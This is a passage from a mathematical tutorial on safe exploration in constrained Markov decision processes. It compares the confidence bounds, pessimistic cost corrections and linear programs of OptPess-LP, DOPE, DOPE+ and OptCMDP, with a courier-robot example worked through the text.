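The Bernstein radius is smaller than the Hoeffding radius when a transition is rare and there is plenty of data. If a transition occurs in 1 per cent of 10,000 visits, a 95 per cent interval for that one probability has a radius of about 0.004 with Bernstein and 0.014 with Hoeffding. For the robot's 100 trips, the Bernstein radius is larger, at 0.244 compared with 0.136, because the transition is not rare (0.34) and the second term is still large.

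### Making all the intervals hold at once

The robot's 95 per cent confidence level applies to one probability at one moment. An agent in a larger problem needs an interval for every cost and every transition probability, recomputed before each episode. With 10 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and 100,000 episodes, there are $HS^2AK=10^9$ intervals for the transitions alone. If each had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, some would almost certainly be wrong.

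The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. To keep the total chance of failure below 5 per cent, the agent can give each of the billion intervals a failure probability of 0.05 divided by a billion. The failure probability enters the radius only through the square root of a logarithm, so a Hoeffding radius becomes only 2.6 times as wide.

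Suppose the robot plans before each of 1,000 episodes and its interval must hold every time. The radius after 100 fast trips is then 0.230 instead of 0.136. The robot may now go fast with probability 0.351, which gives a true expected cost of 0.140.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed number of observations, but a learning agent chooses actions based on earlier results, so the number of observations depends on the data. For instance, the agent may abandon an action after a run of bad outcomes. Liu and colleagues resolve this by imagining that $K$ outcomes are drawn in advance for each state, action and step, and that the agent uncovers the next one at each visit. After $n$ visits, its estimate is the average of the first $n$ outcomes, so an interval that holds for every $n$ from 1 to $K$ is valid however the agent made its choices.

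The good event occurs when all these intervals contain the true values in every episode. Under the good event, the true transition model always belongs to the confidence set, which consists of all models whose transition probabilities lie within their radii of the estimates. The rest of the safety proof needs no further probabilistic argument, because it shows that every policy the agent runs is safe under the good event.

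The bound on the probability of failure is a different multiple of $\delta$ in each paper, so their values of $\delta$ are not directly comparable. The good event has probability at least $1-\delta$ for Liu and colleagues, $1-5\delta$ for Bura and colleagues and $1-14\delta$ for Yu and colleagues. For 95 per cent confidence, a designer would set $\delta$ to 0.05, 0.01 and about 0.0036 respectively.

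### Why overestimating each cost is not enough

Planning with the upper end of each cost interval, $\hat c+b$, and the estimated transitions can fail because it ignores errors in the transitions. The robot's costs are known exactly, so upper bounds on them change nothing, and the robot still goes fast with probability 0.588. The only error is in the estimate of how often it reaches the damaged state.

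To measure such mistakes, write $V_c^{\pi}(P')$ for the expected cost that policy $\pi$ would have if the transition probabilities were $P'$. The true ones are $P$, and $\tilde P$ is the model the agent plans with. The value difference lemma expresses the gap between the two expected costs exactly:

$$V_c^{\pi}(P)-V_c^{\pi}(\tilde P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,\tilde P}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s'}\big(P_h-\tilde P_h\big)(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\,V_{c,h+1}^{\pi}(s';P)\Big].$$

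At each step, the error in each transition probability is multiplied by the expected cost still to come from the state it leads to.

The proof changes the model one step at a time. From any state $s$ at step $h$, the immediate cost is the same under both models and cancels. Adding and subtracting the same term in what remains gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
V_{c,h}^{\pi}(s;P)-V_{c,h}^{\pi}(s;\tilde P)=\sum_a\pi_h(a\mid s)\Big[&\sum_{s'}(P_h-\tilde P_h)(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{c,h+1}^{\pi}(s';P)\\
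&+\sum_{s'}\tilde P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big(V_{c,h+1}^{\pi}(s';P)-V_{c,h+1}^{\pi}(s';\tilde P)\big)\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line in the brackets is the error made at this step. The second is the same difference one step later, averaged over the next state under $\tilde P$. Repeating the substitution up to the last step, after which both values are zero, gives the lemma.

For the robot, only the fast action has an uncertain outcome. The estimate puts 0.06 too little probability on the damaged state, which costs 1, and 0.06 too much on the intact state, which costs 0. The expected cost of each fast trip is therefore 0.06 higher than planned. The policy chooses the fast action with probability 0.588, so it exceeds the budget by 0.035. The same error can add far more cost over a longer horizon. If a damaged robot incurred a cost of 1 at each of 99 later steps, each fast trip would add 5.94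 to the expected cost beyond what was planned.

The expectation in the lemma is taken under $\tilde P$, the model the agent has, and not under the unknown $P$. This allows the agent to treat the possible error as an extra cost. It finds a number $U_h(s,a)$ such that, under the good event,

$$\Big|\sum_{s'}(P_h-\tilde P_h)(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{c,h+1}^{\pi}(s';P)\Big|\le U_h(s,a)$$

for every state, action and step, and adds it to the cost of taking $a$ in $s$. The result is the pessimistic cost:

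$$\bar c_h(s,a)=\hat c_h(s,a)+b_h(s,a)+U_h(s,a).$$

The radius $b$ allows for errors in the cost itself, and the correction $U$ allows for errors in where the action leads.

### The safety proof

Suppose a policy $\pi$ meets the pessimistic constraint, $V_{\bar c}^{\pi}(\tilde P)\le C$. Under the good event,

$$V_c^{\pi}(P)\;\le\;V_c^{\pi}(\tilde P)+V_U^{\pi}(\tilde P)\;\le\;V_{\hat c+b}^{\pi}(\tilde P)+V_U^{\pi}(\tilde P)\;=\;V_{\bar c}^{\pi}(\tilde P)\;\le\;C.$$

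The first inequality follows from the value difference lemma and the choice of $U$. The second holds because no true cost exceeds $\hat c+b$. The equality holds because, under a fixed policy and model, the expected value of a sum of costs is the sum of their expected values. The last inequality is the constraint. So the policy's true expected cost is within the budget.

The argument applies to every policy, so the agent may use all its data to choose any policy that meets the constraint under $\bar c$. For example, it can add large bonuses to the rewards of untried actions without weakening the safety guarantee. The good event also covers every episode, which is how the methods guarantee a whole run without violations. In early episodes, when $\bar c$ is too large for any policy to meet the constraint, the agent runs its baseline policy, which is safe by assumption.

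Choosing the correction $U$ is harder than it looks from the proof. If $U$ is too large, the method is still safe but excludes safe policies with high reward. With successive algorithms, researchers have mainly tried to make $U$ smaller.

### From OptPess-LP to DOPE

OptPess-LP, the zero-violation algorithm of Liu and colleagues, plans with the estimated transitions $\hat P$ and uses a single Hoeffding-type radius for costs and transitions alike, $\beta=\sqrt{Z/n}$ with $Z=\ln(16S^2AHK/\delta)$. Each of the $S$ transition probabilities from a state-action pair is off by at most $\beta$, and the cost to come is at most $H$ from any state. The error at each step is therefore at most $HS\beta$. With one more $\beta$ for the cost itself, the pessimistic cost is

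$$\bar c_h(s,a)=\hat c_h(s,a)+(1+HS)\,\beta_h(s,a).$$

Suppose the problem with 10 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and 100,000 episodes has $\delta=0.05$, and a state-action pair has been visited 10,000 times at a given step. OptPess-LP adds a correction of 10.3 to the pair's estimated cost, although its true cost is at most 1. The budget for an episode is at most 20, so a policy that visits the pair often would exhaust it.

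DOPE, by Bura and colleagues, replaces $S\beta$ by the sum of the Bernstein radii over next states:

$$U_h(s,a)=H\sum_{s'}\beta_h(s'\mid s,a).$$

The sum is smaller because the probabilities of the next states have to add up to 1, so they can't all have a high variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\sum_{s'}\sqrt{\hat P(s')}\le\sqrt S$, and the leading part of the sum is at most $2\sqrt{SL/n}$. The correction therefore grows with $\sqrt S$ instead of $S$. It also adapts to the environment. In the example, it is 7.7 if all ten next states are equally likely, but 3.9 if only two occur and they are equally likely.

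DOPE's printed coefficient is $H$, yet Yu and colleagues restate the same correction with $2H$. The difference goes back to one step of the safety proof. DOPE plans with a model $\tilde P$ that it picks from the confidence set together with the policy. Bura and colleagues bound the difference between $P$ and $\tilde P$ by one radius for each next state. But the confidence set only guarantees that each of the two lies within one radius of the estimate $\hat P$. If they lie on opposite sides of it, they are up to two radii apart:

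$$|P-\tilde P|\le|P-\hat P|+|\hat P-\tilde P|\le 2\beta.$$

The future cost is at most $H$, so this gives $2H$ times the summed radii. OptPess-LP does not need the factor of two because it plans with $\hat P$ itself.

The step in DOPE's proof is therefore incorrect as printed, but the coefficient $H$ is still large enough. Since $P$ and $\tilde P$ each sum to 1, their differences sum to zero, and subtracting the same constant from every value leaves the error unchanged. Subtracting $H/2$ gives

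$$\Big|\sum_{s'}(P-\tilde P)(s')\,V(s')\Big|=\Big|\sum_{s'}(P-\tilde P)(s')\Big(V(s')-\frac H2\Big)\Big|\le\frac H2\cdot 2\sum_{s'}\beta(s')=H\sum_{s'}\beta(s').$$

The values lie between 0 and $H$, so after the subtraction each has absolute value at most $H/2$. This makes up for the missing factor of two, so DOPE's safety guarantee still holds.

### A correction that can grow with more data

Yu and colleagues identify a separate problem, which is that DOPE's correction can increase from one episode to the next, even though more data should never make it larger.

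Suppose an action has two possible next states and has led to the same one on all of its first 100 visits. The estimated variance is zero, so only the second term of each radius remains. On the 101st visit the action leads to the other state. The estimated variance becomes positive, and with $L=17$ the sum of the two radii rises from 1.59 to 1.73. The intervals should widen here, because the agent has just learned that the action is less predictable than it seemed.

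The increase does not affect the safety proof, which applies to each episode separately. It matters for the proof that the baseline policy, once it meets the pessimistic constraint, continues to meet it, because Bura and colleagues assume there that the correction never increases.

To repair the proof, Yu and colleagues replace the summed radii by an upper bound that depends only on the number of visits:

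$$w_h(s,a)=2\sqrt{\frac{S\,\ell}{\max\{1,n_h(s,a)-1\}}}+\frac{14\,S\,\ell}{3\max\{1,n_h(s,a)-1\}}.$$

This is the bound that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives for the summed radii, and it can only fall as visits accumulate. But the repaired correction is no longer smaller when an action has few possible outcomes. In the example, $2Hw$ is 15.7 whatever the frequencies, compared with 10.3 for OptPess-LP. If only the leading terms are compared and the difference in logarithms is ignored, the repaired correction is smaller than OptPess-LP's only when there are more than 16 states.

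### The total-variance argument

The corrections in both OptPess-LP and DOPE allow for the next state to change the future cost by as much as $H$ at every step. A change that large can happen once in an episode, but not at every step. For example, if a machine breaks at the first step and then incurs a cost of 1 at each later step, almost the whole cost of the episode depends on that one transition, and the remaining cost is certain once the machine has broken. DOPE+, by Yu and colleagues, uses this limit to reduce the correction.

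The first step is to measure the error at a single transition by a standard deviation instead of by $H$. Let $\mu$ be the expected value of $V(s')$ under the planning model $\tilde P$. As before, subtracting a constant from all the values does not change the error, so $V$ can be replaced by $V-\mu$. The leading part of each transition error is proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde P(s')/n}$, up to logarithms. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

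$$\sum_{s'}\sqrt{\frac{\tilde P(s')}{n}}\,\big|V(s')-\mu\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac Sn}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s')\big(V(s')-\mu\big)^2}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac Sn}\;\sigma_h(s,a),$$

where $\sigma_h(s,a)$ is the standard deviation of the cost to come, over the random choice of the next state. (The values here belong to the planning model, whereas the value difference lemma contains those of the true model. Yu and colleagues treat the difference as a smaller, separate term.)

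The second step bounds these standard deviations over a whole episode. At the start, the total cost of the episode is uncertain, and each action and each transition resolves some of the uncertainty. By the law of total variance, the variances resolved at the individual steps add up to the variance of the total cost. The transitions' share cannot be larger than the whole, so

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi,\tilde P}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sigma_h^2(s_h,a_h)\Big]\;\le\;\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}c_h(s_h,a_h)\Big).$$

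The total cost lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most of order $H^2$. Yu and colleagues prove a bound of $2H^2$ for the left-hand side. Bounding each $\sigma_h^2$ separately by $H^2$ would give $H^3$.

If the variances sum to at most $2H^2$ over $H$ steps, the standard deviations sum to at most $\sqrt{H\cdot2H^2}$, again by Cauchy–Schwarz, and average at most $\sqrt{2H}$ per step. A coefficient of order $\sqrt H$ can therefore replace $H$. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Yu and colleagues describe the key as controlling the estimation error over each episode. The full correction in the preprint is

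$$U_h(s,a)=8\sqrt H\,w_h(s,a)+4S\sqrt{\frac{HA}{K}}+\frac{2\sqrt{HK/A}\;\ell+\eta}{\max\{1,n_h(s,a)-1\}},$$

with $\eta=(19HS+2H^{1.5}S+10^4H^2S^2)\,\ell^2$.

The table compares the corrections for the state-action pair with 10,000 visits. It leaves out logarithms in the third column.

| Algorithm | Correction for transition errors | Leading growth | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $HS\beta$ | $HS/\sqrt n$ | 10.3 |
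| DOPE, as printed | $H\sum_{s'}\beta(s')$ | $H\sqrt{S/n}$ | 3.9 to 7.7, for the two cases above |
| DOPE, as repaired | $2Hw$ | $H\sqrt{S/n}$ | 15.7 |
| DOPE+ | $8\sqrt H\,w$ plus further terms | $\sqrt{HS/n}$ | 14.0 from the first term alone |

DOPE+ improves growth rates, but its constants are large. Its first term is smaller than the repaired DOPE correction only if $8\sqrt H<2H$, which requires episodes of more than 16 steps. The term with $\eta$ is a much greater obstacle. In the example it is about 18 million after 10,000 visits, large enough to rule out any policy with a realistic chance of visiting the pair. If the logarithm stayed the same, it would take some 180 billion visits to bring the term down to 1. The $\eta$ term shrinks like $1/n$ and the first like $1/\sqrt n$, so the first eventually dominates, which is what matters for a bound on growth. An engineer with a few hundred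 thousand episodes could not use the formula with its printed constants.

### Planning for the worst model

An agent can also guard against transition errors without adding anything to the cost of individual actions. It can require the policy to stay within the budget under every model in the confidence set:

$$\max_{P'\in\mathcal P_k}V_{\hat c+b}^{\pi}(P')\le C,$$

where $\mathcal P_k$ is the confidence set before episode $k$. The safety proof takes one line, because under the good event the true model is in the set and cannot cost more than the worst one. The E4 algorithm (2021) follows this approach and optimises its policies for the worst-case model among those consistent with the observations.

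For the same confidence set, the worst-case constraint is never stricter than DOPE's. The proof that DOPE's correction is large enough assumes only that the true model belongs to the set, so it also applies to the worst model in the set. Every policy that meets DOPE's pessimistic constraint therefore also meets the worst-case one, but the converse can fail.

For the robot, the difference is large. With a radius of 0.136, the worst model has a damage probability of 0.476, so the robot may go fast with probability up to 0.420. DOPE's formula, with the same radius for both next states, adds $2\times(0.136+0.136)=0.543$ to the estimate of 0.34. If the robot plans with the estimated transitions, it may then go fast with probability only up to 0.226, which gives a true expected cost of 0.091, less than half the budget. The added term is four times the radius for two reasons, each contributing a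 factor of two. The formula bounds the cost to come by $H=2$, although it is at most 1. It also includes the error for both the damaged and the intact state, although any probability lost by one is gained by the other.

However, the worst-case constraint makes planning harder. The agent can easily check a single policy by working backwards from the last step and shifting as much probability as the intervals allow towards the most costly next states. But the worst model depends on the policy, so the agent can't fix the model first and then search for the best policy. The worst-case cost is a maximum over many models and is no longer linear in a single occupancy measure. With the pessimistic cost $\bar c$, the budget remains one linear constraint, because $\bar c$ is a fixed table of numbers once the agent has its data.

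## Choosing the next policy: optimistic reward, pessimistic cost and a linear program

The pessimistic cost rules out every policy that might exceed the budget. The agent must still choose among the remaining policies, and its choice determines which data it collects next. If it always runs the policy with the highest estimated reward, it may never try an action that would have been better. Learning methods without a cost limit address this by using optimistic reward estimates, and early methods for unknown CMDPs used optimistic cost estimates as well.

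### OptCMDP: optimism about reward and cost alike

OptCMDP, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, raises each estimated reward to the top of its confidence interval and lowers each estimated cost to the bottom. It then chooses a policy and a transition model together. With rewards in place of the paper's objective costs, the problem before episode $k$ is

$$(\pi_k,P_k)\in\arg\max_{\pi,\;P'\in\mathcal P_k} V_{\hat r+b}^{\pi}(P')\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\hat c-b}^{\pi}(P')\le C.$$

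The agent can set each reward and cost to the favourable end of its interval, because no other value in the interval is better. It still has to search over transition probabilities, because which ones are favourable depends on the policy.

The method needs the best safe policy $\pi^*$ to be among the candidates in every episode. Under the good event it always is. The true model $P$ belongs to the confidence set and the lowered costs are no higher than the true ones, so the pair $(\pi^*,P)$ meets the constraint. The pair that the agent chooses must look at least as good:

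$$V_{\hat r+b}^{\pi_k}(P_k)\;\ge\;V_{\hat r+b}^{\pi^*}(P)\;\ge\;V_r^{\pi^*}(P).$$

Subtracting the true reward of $\pi_k$ from both ends gives a bound on the regret of the episode:

$$V_r^{\pi^*}(P)-V_r^{\pi_k}(P)\;\le\;V_{\hat r+b}^{\pi_k}(P_k)-V_r^{\pi_k}(P).$$

The right-hand side is the planned reward minus the actual reward of the policy that the agent runs, and it does not contain the unknown policy $\pi^*$. This difference can be large only if the policy often visits state-action pairs with wide intervals, and every visit narrows those intervals, so large differences cannot persist.

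The same optimism makes the policies unsafe. For the robot with 34 damaged trips out of 100, OptCMDP plans with a damage probability of 0.204, goes fast with probability 0.979 and has a true expected cost of 0.392, nearly twice the budget. The expected cost is at or over the budget in every episode in which the interval contains the true value of 0.4, because the interval's lower end is then at most 0.4 and the robot goes fast at least half the time. More data reduces the excess but does not remove it. After 10,000 fast trips with an estimate of exactly 0.4, the expected cost is still 0.207.

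### Why pessimism breaks the proof

Replacing the lowered cost with the pessimistic cost $\bar c$ makes the policies safe but may exclude $\pi^*$ from the candidates. For example, the robot's best policy goes fast half the time. With a planned damage probability of 0.476, its estimated cost is 0.238, so it fails the test.

This happens in almost every problem where the cost limit matters. If the limit lowers the best achievable reward, the best safe policy uses the whole budget, so any overestimate of its cost excludes it. The policy remains excluded after any finite amount of data. The planned reward may then be lower than $V_r^{\pi^*}(P)$, and the regret bound fails.

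This loss can occur in practice. The courier robot, for example, meets a paved or a gravel road with equal probability and earns 1 for going fast on the paved road and 0.5 on gravel. Suppose it knows these rewards but not the damage probability, which is 0.4 on both roads. It has recorded damage on 400 of 1,000 fast trips on gravel and on 2 of 5 on the paved road. The upper ends of the 95 per cent intervals for the damage probability are 0.443 for gravel and 1 for the paved road.

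Going fast earns $0.5/0.443=1.13$ per unit of pessimistic cost on gravel and 1 on the paved road. The robot therefore spends its whole budget on gravel and earns 0.226 per episode. Because it never goes fast on the paved road again, the interval there doesn't narrow, and the robot never finds the policy that earns 0.5.

A bonus of 0.13 for going fast on the paved road would make that road the better choice. The robot would then go fast on 40 per cent of its paved trips, which is safe even if every fast trip causes damage. After about eight fast trips on the paved road at the same damage rate, it would be the better choice even without the bonus.

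### Mixing the best policy with the baseline

Liu and colleagues and Bura and colleagues determine how large the bonus must be in general by considering a mixture of two policies. They mix $\pi^*$, which earns the most reward but fails the pessimistic test, with the baseline policy $\pi_b$, which earns less but has slack in the cost constraint. The agent never computes this mixture. The version below is for DOPE.

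The first step is to bound how much the pessimistic cost can overestimate. The estimate $\hat c$ may be too high by $b$, and $\bar c$ adds another $b$ and the correction $U$ for transition errors. Under the true model, the expected overestimate for a policy $\pi$ is therefore at most

$$G^{\pi}=\mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(2b_h+U_h\big)(s_h,a_h)\Big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad V_{\bar c}^{\pi}(P)\le V_c^{\pi}(P)+G^{\pi}.$$

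We can mix $\pi^*$ with the baseline by tossing a biased coin before the episode, then following $\pi^*$ throughout with probability $\alpha$ and the baseline throughout with probability $1-\alpha$. This mixture is not itself an ordinary policy, because later actions depend on the result of the toss. But the set of occupancy measures is convex, so some ordinary policy has the same expected reward and cost.

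Both expected values are averages with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. The mixture passes the pessimistic test if

$$(1-\alpha)\big(C_b+G^{\pi_b}\big)+\alpha\big(C+G^{\pi^*}\big)\le C.$$

Substituting $C_b=C-D$ and cancelling $C$ turns this into $\alpha G^{\pi^*}\le(1-\alpha)(D-G^{\pi_b})$. The largest weight that satisfies it is

$$\alpha=\frac{D-G^{\pi_b}}{D-G^{\pi_b}+G^{\pi^*}}.$$

The start-up phase lasts long enough for the baseline's overestimate $G^{\pi_b}$ to fall below the slack, which makes the weight positive. From then on, the mixture visits every situation that $\pi^*$ visits. Bura and colleagues use this to address the concern that only the baseline might pass the test, which would stop the agent from learning anything new.

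Compared with $\pi^*$, the mixture loses $(1-\alpha)(V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_b})$ in reward. Suppose the agent adds a bonus of $\rho$ for each unit of possible overestimate, that is, $\rho(2b+U)$ for every state-action pair. The mixture then collects an expected bonus of

$$\rho\big[(1-\alpha)G^{\pi_b}+\alpha G^{\pi^*}\big]=\rho(1-\alpha)D,$$

because $\alpha G^{\pi^*}=(1-\alpha)(D-G^{\pi_b})$ at the largest weight. The bonus covers the loss if

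$$\rho\;\ge\;\frac{V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_b}}{D}.$$

The agent doesn't know the numerator, but the expected rewards of any two policies differ by at most $H$, so $\rho=H/D$ is always enough.

The ratio $H/D$ bounds the reward lost for each unit of budget that the overestimate uses up. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the baseline frees $D$ units of the budget and gives up at most $H$ units of reward, or at most $H/D$ per unit freed. When the baseline's cost is close to the budget, $D$ is small and the ratio is large.

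One more $b$ allows for errors in the estimated reward, which may be too low. It can carry the same factor because $H/D$ is at least 1. The optimistic reward of DOPE is

$$\bar r_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\frac HD\big(3b_h(s,a)+U_h(s,a)\big).$$

With this bonus the mixture's planned reward is at least the true reward of $\pi^*$. The mixture, paired with the true model, is a candidate in the agent's problem, so the chosen pair does at least as well:

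$$V_{\bar r}^{\pi_k}(P_k)\;\ge\;V_{\bar r}^{\text{mix}}(P)\;\ge\;V_r^{\pi^*}(P).$$

The regret of the episode is again at most the planned reward minus the actual reward of $\pi_k$. However, the repair makes the bonus in the planned reward much larger, and the regret bound has to account for this.

### The bonus for the robot

After 100 fast trips, the robot plans with a damage probability of 0.476. Its baseline is to go slow, which has no cost and leaves a slack of 0.2. The best policy appears to have a cost of 0.238, so the mixture can give it a weight of $0.2/0.238=0.84$, and the robot goes fast with probability 0.42.

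| Policy | Probability of going fast | Pessimistic cost | Expected reward | Reward with a bonus of 0.152 on fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Best safe policy | 0.5 | 0.238 | 0.6 | 0.676 |
| Mixture | 0.42 | 0.2 | 0.536 | 0.6 |

The mixture loses 0.064 in reward. It goes fast 42 per cent of the time, so a bonus of $0.064/0.42$, or about 0.152, for going fast makes up the loss. The formula for $\rho$ gives the same result. The best policy earns 0.4 more than the baseline, so the factor is $0.4/0.2=2$, and the pessimistic cost overestimates the damage probability by 0.076, which gives $2\times0.076=0.152$.

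The robot could not have computed this bonus, because doing so requires the true damage probability and the reward of the best policy. DOPE's formula uses only quantities that the agent knows. It replaces the factor of 2 with $H/D=10$, and the actual overestimate of 0.076 with the correction $U$, which is 0.543 for this robot with the same radius of 0.136 for both next states. The prescribed bonus is therefore $10 \times 0.543 = 5.43$, about 36 times the smallest one that works and more than five times the true reward for going fast.

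Such a bonus does not affect safety, and here it would not change the policy, because going fast already gives more reward than going slow. In larger problems, an excessive bonus makes the agent spend many episodes on little-tried actions that are unlikely to increase its reward.

### One episode of OptPess-LP

OptPess-LP, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, plans in the estimated model $\hat P$. Before and during each episode the agent does the following.

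1. It computes the estimates $\hat P$, $\hat r$ and $\hat c$ from its counts, along with the common radius $\beta$.
2. It forms the pessimistic cost $\bar c=\hat c+(1+HS)\beta$ and the optimistic reward
$$\bar r=\hat r+(1+HS)\Big(1+\frac{4H}{D}\Big)\beta.$$
3. It evaluates the baseline policy with $\bar c$ and $\hat P$. If the result is at least $(C+C_b)/2$, halfway between the baseline's cost and the budget, it selects the baseline and skips the next step.
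4. Otherwise it solves the ordinary linear program over occupancy measures, with $\hat P$, $\bar r$ and $\bar c$ in place of the true quantities, and obtains the policy by division.
5. It runs the selected policy for $H$ steps and records the states, actions, rewards and costs.
6. It adds the new observations to its counts.

The factor $4H/D$ comes from the same mixture argument, applied in the estimated model. The factor $H/D$ in that argument doubles because the rule in step 3 guarantees only half of the slack. It doubles again because the estimated cost of $\pi^*$ may be too high by the error $(1+HS)\beta$, and the pessimistic cost adds the same amount once more.

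The best policy may appear to earn less in the estimated model than it does in the true one, and the remaining 1 in the second bracket of the bonus makes up for this.

### One episode of DOPE

DOPE stands for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration". It is doubly optimistic because the agent adds a bonus to the reward and also chooses a favourable model.

1. The agent computes its estimates, the radii and the confidence set $\mathcal P_k$.
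2. It forms the pessimistic cost $\bar c=\hat c+b+U$ and the optimistic reward $\bar r=\hat r+\frac HD(3b+U)$, where $U=H\sum_{s'}\beta(s')$.
3. In the first $K_0$ episodes, a number fixed in advance, it selects the baseline policy and skips the next step.
4. In later episodes it selects a policy and a model together:
$$(\pi_k,P_k)\in\arg\max_{\pi,\;P'\in\mathcal P_k}V_{\bar r}^{\pi}(P')\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\bar c}^{\pi}(P')\le C.$$
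5. It runs the selected policy in the real environment and records what happens. The model $P_k$ has no further use.
6. It updates its counts.

The safety proof holds whichever model the agent picks in the fourth step, because the correction $U$ in DOPE's cost table already covers the change in a policy's expected cost between the true model and any other model in the confidence set. Like DOPE, OptCMDP picks a model in which its policy appears to have a low cost, but its cost table lacks this correction, and its policies exceed the budget.

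For the robot, the most favourable damage probability in the interval is 0.204. Adding the correction of 0.543 gives a planned cost of 0.747 per fast trip, so the robot may go fast with probability 0.268. The true expected cost is then 0.107. Even if the true damage probability were at the top of the interval, the expected cost would be 0.127, well under the budget. If the plan used the estimate of 0.34 instead of 0.204, with the same correction, the robot could go fast with probability only 0.226. Using the favourable model therefore recovers some of the reward lost to pessimism.

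The choice of model also simplifies the regret proof. Because the true model is a candidate, the proof can compare the mixture with $\pi^*$ under the true transition probabilities. DOPE therefore does not need the correction that OptPess-LP includes in its bonus to account for planning in the estimated model.

The table compares the bonuses in two cases. For the robot, the calculations use the radius of 0.136 throughout and omit the terms for errors in rewards and costs, because the rewards and costs are known. The OptPess-LP calculation for the robot uses three states (start, damaged and intact). The larger problem is the earlier one with 10 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and 100,000 episodes, now with a slack of 5.

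| Algorithm | Robot, fast action after 100 trips | Larger problem, a pair after 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | 33 | 176 |
| DOPE | 5.4 | 17 to 32 |

The true reward of an action is at most 1, and the total reward in an episode of the larger problem is at most 20. After 10,000 visits, OptPess-LP still adds almost nine times that maximum total to the reward of a single action. DOPE's bonus is several times smaller, and in the larger problem it depends on how many next states actually occur.

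### The extended linear program

DOPE's fourth step can't be written as the ordinary linear program because it chooses the transition model as well as the policy. The program's flow equations multiply the occupancy measure by the transition probabilities, so they are no longer linear when both are unknown.

OptCMDP has the same difficulty, and Efroni and colleagues solve it by treating the product itself as the unknown:

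$$z_h(s,a,s')=P'_h(s'\mid s,a)\,q_h(s,a).$$

This is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$, takes action $a$ and moves to $s'$. Summing over $s'$ gives back the occupancy measure. With DOPE's rewards and costs, the extended linear program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{z}\quad&\sum_{h,s,a,s'}z_h(s,a,s')\,\bar r_h(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad&\sum_{h,s,a,s'}z_h(s,a,s')\,\bar c_h(s,a)\le C,\\
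&\sum_{a}\sum_{y}z_h(s,a,y)=\sum_{u}\sum_{a}z_{h-1}(u,a,s)\quad\text{for every }s\text{ and }h=2,\dots,H,\\
&\sum_{a}\sum_{y}z_1(s,a,y)=1\text{ if }s=s_1\text{ and }0\text{ otherwise},\\
&z_h(s,a,s')\le\big(\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)+\beta_h(s'\mid s,a)\big)\sum_{y}z_h(s,a,y),\\
&z_h(s,a,s')\ge\big(\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)-\beta_h(s'\mid s,a)\big)\sum_{y}z_h(s,a,y),\\
&z_h(s,a,s')\ge0,
\end{aligned}
$$

where the last three lines hold for every $s$, $a$, $s'$ and $h$. The flow equations no longer contain transition probabilities, because $z$ already records where the agent goes.

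The two constraints with $\hat P$ and $\beta$ keep the model inside the confidence set. Dividing each by the sum on its right-hand side gives the usual condition that $P'$ lies within one radius of the estimate. In the multiplied-out form above, they are linear in $z$ because $\hat P$ and $\beta$ are fixed once the agent has its data.

From the solution, the agent recovers the model and the policy by division:

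$$P_{k,h}(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{z_h(s,a,s')}{\sum_y z_h(s,a,y)},\qquad \pi_{k,h}(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_{s'}z_h(s,a,s')}{\sum_{b,s'}z_h(s,b,s')}.$$

Where a denominator is zero, the plan never reaches that situation, and any policy or any model in the confidence set will do.

For the robot, the solution at the first step assigns probability 0.0546 to "fast, damaged", 0.2130 to "fast, intact" and 0.7324 to "slow, intact". The probability of going fast is therefore 0.0546 + 0.2130 = 0.2676, and the damage probability of the favourable model is 0.0546 / 0.2676 = 0.204.

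The program can choose the policy and the model in a single maximisation because both are chosen to maximise reward. The worst-case constraint cannot be formulated this way because its model is chosen to maximise cost, which the policy must keep within the limit.

### The size of the programs

The extended program has $S^2AH$ variables, $S$ times as many as the ordinary one. Bura and colleagues test DOPE on a media player that receives packets from a wireless base station. The state is the number of packets in the buffer, from 0 to 20. The two actions are fast and slow service, and an episode has 10 steps.

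| | Ordinary program | Extended program |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | $21\times2\times10=420$ | $21\times2\times21\times10=8{,}820$ |
| Flow and starting equations | 210 | 210 |
| Budget constraints | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence-set constraints | none | 17,640 |

Neither program is hard for modern software to solve, but the agent has to solve one before almost every episode. The difference in size between the two programs also grows quickly. For a grid of 625 cells with 4 actions and 100 steps, the ordinary program has 250,000 variables and the extended one has about 156 million.

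Prior knowledge can reduce the number of variables. In the media player, the buffer changes by at most one packet per step. A designer who knows this can drop all other transitions, which leaves 1,220.

Efroni and colleagues also propose OptCMDP-bonus, a variant that avoids the extended program. It plans in the estimated model, adding a bonus of about $b+H\sum_{s'}\beta(s')$ to the reward and subtracting it from the cost. Like OptCMDP, it can exceed the budget. Its program has only $SAH$ variables, but the planned values can fall outside the range from 0 to $H$ in which true values must lie. In the paper's cost-minimising form, a planned total can be as low as about $-\sqrt S\,H^2$. The regret bound grows with $K$ at the same rate as for OptCMDP but has a much larger constant part.

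Without a budget, the agent could truncate impossible values at each step of backward induction. A linear program over occupancy measures doesn't compute a value for each state, so the agent can't truncate values this way. Efroni and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm can combine truncation with a budget.

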